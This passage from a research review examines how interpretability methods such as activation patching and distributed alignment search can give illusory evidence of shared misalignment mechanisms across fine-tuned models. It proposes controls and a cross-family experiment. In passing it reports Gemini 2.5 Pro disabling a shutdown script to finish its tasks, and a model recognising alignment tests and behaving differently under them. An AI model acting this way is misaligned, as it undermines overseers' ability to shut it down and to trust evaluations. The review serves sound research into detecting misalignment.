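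Their own test restricts every MLP neuron downstream of the intervention to the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. In the three larger models, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on planted pathways that spread over 128 existing neurons and kept each one within its range, so that only the combination was unusual. A refinement that compares combinations of neurons helped in most cases, but in Qwen2.5-7B it was still no better than guessing on pronouns.

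When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. They also prevented DAS from using the model's genuine gender direction and the 32 main directions in which the activations vary. It still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through planted pathways. A high IIA is therefore not evidence of the natural mechanism if the search could have found an easier pathway.

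These results don't show how common false pathways are in ordinary models. In unmodified versions of the four models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was the restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure for verbs was about 30% when the researchers excluded only a few directions. This is fairly reassuring about ordinary patching, but the check rarely detects false successes that don't involve out-of-range neurons. In the models with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with at least 80% of those that did involve such neurons.

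### When a part does more than the whole

Learned directions often change a model's output more than copying the entire activation does, which is odd because the whole contains the part. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why this happens. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' activations and let $w$ be the gradient, which records how sensitive the output is to each coordinate. Patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by approximately

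$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

The effects of patching along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of patching everything. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching everything only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

For example, take $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $w = (1,1)$. Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.21, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. The halfway patch has a larger effect than the full patch because it also changes the second coordinate, which is the same in both runs. If $w$ is $(0,1)$ instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is a two-dimensional case of the dormant-pathway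 illusion.

DAS usually learns its direction with a cross-entropy objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on 90 tasks in fourteen models. At the last state before the output, patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Patching only the learned direction there had a larger effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The median effect was 1.6 to 3 times that of patching the whole activation, depending on the model. When they trained from the same starting points with an objective of matching the network's own effect, the learned direction's effect was typically within 3% of it. The excess therefore came mostly from the training objective.

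The same tendency appeared inside six smaller models, where DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small; the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

A learned direction can create a false match between two models. Suppose it shifts the output by 80% of the total effect in both the medical and the financial fine-tune. If patching the whole activation at the same location also gives 80% in the medical model but only 5% in the financial one, most of the financial result came from training the direction to produce the effect. Optimisation can produce the same effect at that location in both models, even though the location normally does different things in them.

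Much of the evidence on emergent misalignment is less exposed to this problem, because researchers compute the misalignment direction by averaging rather than training it to have a large effect. In most of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, such directions had 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching. Haseeb and Tahir copied the entire outputs of attention heads, so they had no direction to train. Methods that learn rotations, including Model Alignment Search, need more care.

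### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to patch the whole activation at the same location and report the learned intervention's effect as a multiple of the whole-activation effect. A researcher comparing two models should do this in both. If patching the whole activation has no effect in one model, a learned effect there is not evidence that the model uses that location. Some locations matter only in combination, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also patch each location together with another part of the sentence and use the larger of the two effects as the reference.

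Comparing effect sizes isn't enough to identify an illusory direction. In the three-neuron network, the illusory patch and the whole-state patch both give exactly 5. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues defend as genuine had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), so a larger effect doesn't prove that a direction is illusory. For directions inside an MLP layer, researchers can also remove the part of the direction that has no effect through the output weights and see whether the patch still works.

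A second check is to keep later activations within their natural range, as Liu and Chen do. Each model needs its own range, measured on its own unpatched answers. If the effect of a shared direction persists under this restriction in the medical model but disappears in the financial one, the original match was misleading. Researchers can also build the restriction into the search. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, penalising unnatural later activations cut the share of DAS successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty didn't help much when the genuine direction was unavailable, since almost all the remaining successes were still false. Grant and colleagues instead penalise the distance between the patched activation and the average natural activation with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced divergence without lowering IIA,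 but they caution that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

Testing on held-out inputs can catch maps that memorise their training data. When *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tested its flexible maps on sentences with names that were absent from training, IIA was low. For misaligned models, rewording the same questions would be a weak version of this test, and using new kinds of task would be a stronger one. But held-out inputs don't expose a false pathway that works equally well on every input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on new sentence templates with two names, its effect still exceeded the whole-state effect in all 13 cases.

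A researcher can test whether the method is too powerful by repeating the entire search, with the same kind of map and the same amount of training, on a copy of the model with random weights. If the score is about as high as in the real model, it comes from the map itself. A low score doesn't fully rule out the problem, because a trained model may have dormant pathways that a random network lacks.

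For two fine-tunes of one starting model, the starting model is a better control, as it is for stitching. The researcher can label prompts by whether the fine-tunes answer them harmfully, then search the starting model for a subspace that produces the same pattern when exchanged. The starting model probably has the same dormant pathways, but it answers those prompts harmlessly. If the search works equally well in the starting model, finding a matching subspace in both fine-tunes is not evidence that they use it to misbehave.

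## How strict the standard should be, and how current studies meet it

Few laboratories will run every possible control on every pair of models, so researchers have to decide how much evidence is enough. Some ask only that an explanation be good enough for its intended use. Others want researchers to state, for every causal claim, what the experiment estimates and the assumptions under which that estimate answers the question.

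### The pragmatic view

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why a Google DeepMind team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a safety goal and chooses a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards that goal. In one of the paper's examples, Anthropic's alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model often recognised the tests and behaved accordingly. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. This result was useful even if the vector was not the model's only representation of being in a test.

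This approach works well for testing repairs. A developer who wants to know whether a direction from the medical fine-tune repairs the financial one can ablate that direction in the financial model and count the harmful answers, without needing a theory of when two mechanisms are the same.

Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, largely improving how accurately these reconstruct activations, but they found it hard to say what the improvements meant. They learned more from practical tasks, where their prediction that classifiers built on autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better proved mostly false.

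The pragmatic view is still strict. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions, yet miss strategic deception. They also hold experiments on deliberately constructed model organisms to a higher standard, because such models may have quirks that don't generalise. Nearly all the evidence on emergent misalignment comes from models of this kind.

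### The stricter view

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reply that success on a proxy task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail elsewhere. They ask researchers to specify three things:

- The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly.
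- The intervention class is the set of changes to the model that the question is about.
- The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart.

For an exchange of attention heads, the estimand might be the average change in the misalignment rate, over a defined set of prompts, when a donor's outputs replace the target's. The equivalence class would then include every pair of mechanisms that gives the same change, even if the heads respond to different features of the prompt. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

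In one of Nanda and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its reasoning, concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, after which it always complied. The new instruction is a good fix, and its success, together with the written reasoning, is decent evidence of confusion. But a model that prioritised finishing its task over a polite request might also have obeyed an explicit order, so compliance alone doesn't identify the cause.

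Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to follow a practice from econometrics. A paper would say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. It would then list the assumptions in a numbered section, explain what would count against each one, and discuss how the conclusions change if they fail. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions:

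- The chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- The patch does not activate dormant pathways.
- The metric captures the behaviour in question.

Haseeb and Tahir do fairly well by this standard. They say they have not found a complete circuit, and they distinguish a preference between fixed responses from behaviour in free generation. But they do not discuss dormant pathways, which two fine-tunes of one starting model would probably share.

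### What the audits found

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have refuted its causal claim, although three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five papers treated a validation score, such as the size of an ablation effect, as if it were enough to support a causal claim, and three did so in part.

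A second audit, with two coders and 30 papers, again found no section on assumptions. This is very weak evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not normally reveal such a section. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers substituted a validation score for an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. The coders also agreed little about whether papers disclosed assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu attribute this to unclear papers, but an unclear coding rule could also cause it. The audit of ten papers is more convincing, though only one person did the coding. Lin and Liu also chose those papers deliberately, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is.

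In a similar count, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half of 186 claims in 50 papers could be read as stronger than the method supported. They inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they acknowledge that researchers may use these verbs by convention.

One reasonable objection is that compulsory sections on assumptions would turn into boilerplate. Lin and Liu accept this risk and want reviewers to look for substantive assumptions and tests. They point out that disclosure did not end disputes in econometrics. But it gave critics something specific to attack, which would help here too.

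### When a direct test is enough

Nanda and colleagues use the failure of autoencoder classifiers on unfamiliar data to show the value of testing on a task, while Joshi and colleagues use it to show what happens when the training data do not determine which features should generalise. Both readings seem right. The task exposed the failure, but only because someone thought to test on different data, and the theoretical explanation came afterwards.

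A claim that two models share a mechanism is useful for predicting what will happen in untested models, including ones that don't exist yet. A developer who can test a repair on every model that needs it doesn't need such a claim. The pragmatic standard is therefore sufficient for repairing the models at hand, but extrapolating to other models requires the stricter one.

The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds, since Joshi and colleagues tie the required evidence to the task. Building a simple classifier requires less precise knowledge of a model's internal variables than steering does, and steering requires less than editing individual facts. When the aim is to understand something, Nanda and colleagues accept a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, such as predicting that one repair will work on both models and another on neither because the models share a mechanism.

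### Two proposed acceptance rules

Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes a rule for deciding whether a mechanism is the same across related settings. Long's settings are languages, but the rule could treat two fine-tuned models as two settings. It combines four kinds of test:

- Necessity: ablating the components lowers the behaviour score by at least a set amount.
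- Sufficiency: patching them from a source with a different meaning shifts the score in the predicted direction by at least a set amount.
- Stability: patching them from a source with the same meaning in another setting changes almost nothing.
- Cue-only patches: patching components that track a superficial cue, such as which language the text is in, also changes almost nothing.

Where activations in two settings have different coordinates, Long learns a translation map on separate data and limits how far the translated activation may lie from the original. If $T(e)$ is the share of tests that the mechanism passes in setting $e$, the rule accepts it when

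$$\min_e T(e) \ge \eta.$$

Using the minimum means a strong result in one model cannot make up for a weak one in the other. Researchers set $\eta$ by running the same tests on placebo circuits, such as random ones, and choosing a threshold that few of these circuits reach.

The threshold has to be chosen carefully because a component that does nothing passes every stability test. If the four kinds of test are equally common and superficial cues have no effect, such a component scores 0.5. Requiring a minimum score on each kind of test would be safer. Long also acknowledges that several redundant circuits could pass, so passing doesn't show that a mechanism is unique. Long's paper proposes a protocol but reports no results, so we don't yet know how often real circuits would pass.

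The other rule, *Criterion E6 — Cross-Architecture Generalization* from the interpretability project Mechanistic Validity, requires a mechanism to appear in a second model family. A larger or smaller model from the same family does not count. Researchers must state what they will accept as a match, such as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the directions that two heads write, and what score they would expect by chance. The project rates its own cross-family work only as "proposed" because it has compared structure but not finished any ablations or exchanges between families. That caution is right, since a structural match alone does not establish that the models share a mechanism.

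The same project also uses "triangulated" in a different sense, to describe a finding supported by methods that make different assumptions. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* treats agreement between two variants of patching as closer to replication, because both assume the same causal model. By this standard, ablating a misalignment direction after steering with it would add less independent support than it seems to, since any flaw in how researchers extracted the direction affects both tests.

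### What each claim needs

To say that a repair will transfer, a researcher needs to try it on a sample of the models it is meant for, with random controls and checks on coherence and side effects. The sample must be larger than current studies use. If a repair succeeds on all $n$ models drawn at random from some population, we can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

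of that population. For the two other fine-tunes that Soligo and colleagues repaired, the limit is 78%. With 30 successes it would be about 10%. The population is hard to define as well, because, as Trott points out, it is unclear which reference class a given model belongs to. Evidence of a shared mechanism could reduce the number of trials needed, but the repair itself may work for an unrelated reason, such as making every answer more cautious.

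To claim that two models share components, researchers need evidence from inside both. They should find the components separately in each model, show that reverting them reduces misbehaviour more than reverting random ones, and swap them between the models, comparing the effect with that of the target's own components. They also need controls using a harmless donor and a different trait. The claim should specify which components it covers. For example, Haseeb and Tahir's three fine-tunes share three of their top five heads, but their full rankings of 368 heads correlate at only 0.46 to 0.60.

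To claim that two models use the same algorithm, a study needs to name an algorithm with inner variables, restrict the alignment maps it allows, and show that rival algorithms fail the same tests. Alternatively, it can use a comparison like the one Sun and Toneva propose, which doesn't require naming an algorithm.

### Misalignment has no single correct token

Causal abstraction works best when the algorithm predicts one definite output. In Long's main example, a model translates into French, and the score compares gender-inclusive with masculine or feminine forms at the first word where these forms differ. A misaligned answer has no comparable word to score. It might recommend a crime, flatter the user or leave out a warning, and the same model will often give a harmless answer to the same prompt.

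Random sampling alone limits how high interchange intervention accuracy can be. Suppose an internal variable completely controls misalignment, but the model gives a misaligned answer only 40% of the time when the variable is on and 2% of the time when it is off. If half the exchanges switch it on and half switch it off, a perfect exchange produces the predicted kind of answer in only $(0.40 + 0.98)/2 = 69\%$ of cases. The algorithm should therefore predict a rate for each prompt, which researchers should compare with the observed rate. This takes many samples, because at a true rate of 30% the standard error is 11 percentage points with 16 answers per prompt and 3 points with 200.

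Researchers can instead use a less noisy measure. Haseeb and Tahir traced heads by their effect on the misalignment direction to avoid reducing misalignment to one token. Nadaf relied mainly on the log-probability margin. Both measures are precise, but neither measures the behaviour directly. A forced choice, such as whether a patient should see a doctor, would supply a correct token for one decision but would not show that the same variable controls the model's views on power or money.

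Studies can probably meet the strictest criterion for narrow decisions like that one, and then for a set of them. They don't yet seem able to meet it for misalignment as a whole, because nobody has written down an algorithm that predicts the effect of each exchange.

### How the main studies compare

The next table compares ten studies of emergent misalignment on six criteria. "Donor ablation" includes removing a feature or subspace that several models share, and "induction" means causing misbehaviour in a well-behaved model. A dash means no known test.

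| Study | Donor ablation | Induction | Activation exchange | Common algorithm | Different starting models | Other traits as control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Yes, in training | Yes | Starting model only | – | – | – |
| Vetter and colleagues | Mixed | Yes | – | – | Four, by description | – |
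| Drake and Eberstadt | – | Weak | – | – | Two, same pretraining | – |
| Loos and Eberle | – | Yes | Starting model only | – | Three, separately | Harmless habits |
| Li and colleagues | Failed | – | – | – | – | – |
| Nadaf | Partial | Yes | – | – | – | Style and topic |
| Haseeb and Tahir | – | Internal shift only | Partial | – | – | – |
| Syed | Failed controls | Weak or none | – | – | Four families | Secure code |

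Soligo and colleagues show the clearest successful transfer of a repair, but only between fine-tunes of one checkpoint. Wang and colleagues make a good case that GPT-4o has a common control point, but other models may not have one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu provide better evidence that the control point is specific to broad misalignment, since blocking it left the narrow behaviour mostly intact. Vetter and colleagues cover more models than most but match features only by their descriptions. Drake and Eberstadt ran a harder test than Soligo and colleagues by transferring between checkpoints, and found a correspondingly small effect.

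Loos and Eberle show where misalignment travels in the prompt and that this route isn't specific to misalignment. Li and colleagues rule out a universal repair, but they test only one pair of models. Nadaf has the best evidence that a structure in the starting model can produce misalignment, and weaker evidence that finished fine-tuned models depend on it. Haseeb and Tahir come closest to testing for shared components. Only Syed tries a repair across model families with proper controls, which makes the negative result valuable.

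For a test to succeed, Syed also required every control direction to have less than half the effect of the real one. No transferred direction met this requirement. Syed also trained a Qwen model on secure code as a control. The resulting direction could not separate the fine-tuned model's activations from the starting model's, whereas the insecure-code direction separated 99.6% of them. This suggests that the insecure-code direction isn't just a by-product of fine-tuning on code.

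In Nadaf's comparison with other traits, subspaces for writing style agreed across domains even more than those for a reckless speaker did (0.80 against 0.51), so agreement across domains is not specific to harmful personas. In Nadaf's favour, the common reckless-speaker subspace overlapped the style subspace by only 0.18, below a limit of 0.30 set in advance, though this compares the subspaces' geometry and not their effects on behaviour.

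Bakman and colleagues, by contrast, found that the misalignment vectors from different domains were nearly at right angles in their models, which misapplied acceptable advice. Fine-tuning a model to misbehave in several domains therefore doesn't automatically produce similar directions, which makes the agreement among the medical, financial and sports models more informative.

### A stable phenomenon first

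Researchers need to know that a behaviour is stable before they compare the mechanisms behind it. *An Emergent Mirage*, the July 2026 replication, gives reason to check. It trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The apparent quick realignment came mostly from differences in response length, and the second round of risky training brought the misalignment back only after the researchers matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers.

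The replication also tested an internal sign of misalignment. Earlier work by Turner and colleagues had reported that the adapter's weights turn sharply in a new direction around the time misalignment appears. If $a_t$ is the adapter's vector at training step $t$, one can measure the turn as

$$\cos(a_{t-5} - a_t,\; a_{t+5} - a_t),$$

which is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they double back. *An Emergent Mirage* found a spike near step 200 of the first round, but the spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers, and it did not recur in later rounds. The comparison is weaker than it could be, because the spike comes from runs with a rank-1 adapter and the misalignment rates cited for it come from runs with larger ones.

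These results weaken the evidence that realignment is easy and that one internal sign is reliable. The paper reproduced the initial misalignment in both set-ups, so its results don't show that emergent misalignment is an illusion, and it doesn't claim that they do. It used one starting model and concentrated on one dataset.

Li and colleagues found that evil scores are also sensitive to small changes in a question's wording. They added a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight standard questions, in 200 variations, and sampled 30 answers to each. In four fine-tunes, this moved the evil score for the same question by an average of 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. A model's position along its misalignment direction did not reliably predict these changes, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.69 in the three models tested. A direction fitted specifically to predict evil scores did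 better, at 0.53 to 0.75, so the variation isn't just noise. A mechanism identified on one wording of a question may therefore not explain the answers to another.

This instability can create a false match. Suppose the harmful medical and financial answers are both shorter than the starting model's usual answers. Both fine-tunes will learn to be brief, and the heads that control length may then rank highly in both. Reverting those heads might reduce judged misalignment by making the answers longer, which leaves room for warnings. A researcher could easily conclude that the models share a mechanism for misalignment when they only share one for brevity.

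Instability can also hide a real match or exaggerate a difference. If two medical fine-tunes with different random seeds use different heads, a difference between a medical and a financial fine-tune can't be attributed to the data. Researchers therefore need several runs on each dataset to compare the variation between datasets with the variation within one.

### A decisive experiment

A stronger test would use two model families, such as Qwen and Llama. In each, researchers would train at least five models on harmful advice, five on good advice of the same length, and five to be sycophantic. They would then compare mechanisms only if the harmful-advice models were broadly misaligned across seeds and across rewordings of the test questions.

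The researchers would then use harmless text to learn a map between the two untouched starting models, and freeze it. Because the map is never trained on a misaligned model's activations, it can't learn to convert arbitrary activations into harmful answers. The text should include ordinary fiction with unpleasant characters, or the map may lose the part of the activations that matters. There should also be plenty of text. Syed fitted each map on the same 115 prompts later used to test it. A linear map fitted to 115 examples can carry at most 115 independent directions, while the activations of even small language models have over a thousand dimensions.

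Before testing misalignment, the researchers would check that the map works by transferring a harmless behavior, such as always answering in German, using the whole residual stream. If this check failed, they could learn nothing from a failure to transfer misalignment.

For the main test, they would find a small subspace that controls misalignment in each family, using one set of prompts, and exchange only that subspace on new ones. Let $r_B$ be the misalignment rate of target B, and let $A_0$ and $B_0$ be the two starting models. The share of B's own effect that donor A recovers is

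$$Q = \frac{r_{B \leftarrow A} - r_{B \leftarrow A_0}}{r_B - r_{B \leftarrow B_0}}.$$

Subtracting the result for $A_0$ removes whatever the map does by itself. The researchers would publish their thresholds beforehand. They might, for example, require the 95% interval for $Q$ to lie above 0.5 in both directions, and the intervals for the good-advice and sycophantic donors to lie below 0.2. They would also report the raw rates for each donor, for which three explanations make different predictions:

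| Donor from the other family | Shared mechanism specific to misalignment | General channel for learned traits | Artefact of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | more misalignment | more misalignment | more misalignment |
| Sycophantic | no change | more sycophancy | more misalignment |
| Good advice | no change | no change | more misalignment |

Only the controls can distinguish these explanations, because all three predict the same result for the misaligned donor. If that donor had no effect but the German habit did transfer, the model families would probably differ at that location, although the map could still have lost something specific to harmful text.

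The test would use 100 new prompts, 50 answers to each, and seven conditions (the target's own value, the two starting models, the three donors and a random subspace). Each pair of models would therefore need 35,000 answers in each direction, which is feasible for models with a few billion parameters. Success would support the claim that the models share an internal state, but not yet that they share an algorithm. The researchers could test for a shared algorithm by repeating the exchange across tasks, from advice to critique, which would distinguish the persona graph from the similarity graph.
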